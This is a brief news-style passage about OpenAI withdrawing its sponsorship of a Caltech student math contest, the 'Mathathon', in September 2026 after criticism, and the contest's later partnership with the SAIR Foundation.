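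OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of the Mathathon, an event organized by Caltech students, on 10 September. Dan Roberts, a research leader there, acknowledged that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was disruptive and said OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (凤凰网, 2026). The organizers replied that they had not meant to cause such a stir and wanted to keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics at a confusing time. They also thanked their critics for the feedback. *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (LAist, 2026) was still covering the backlash at the end of the month.

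The contest later gained a new partner, the SAIR Foundation. Learning Curve's podcast episode *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, released in late November or later, links to the contest as the "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon" on the foundation's competition site. The students had lost a major sponsor because of the critics, but they don't seem to have abandoned the contest.
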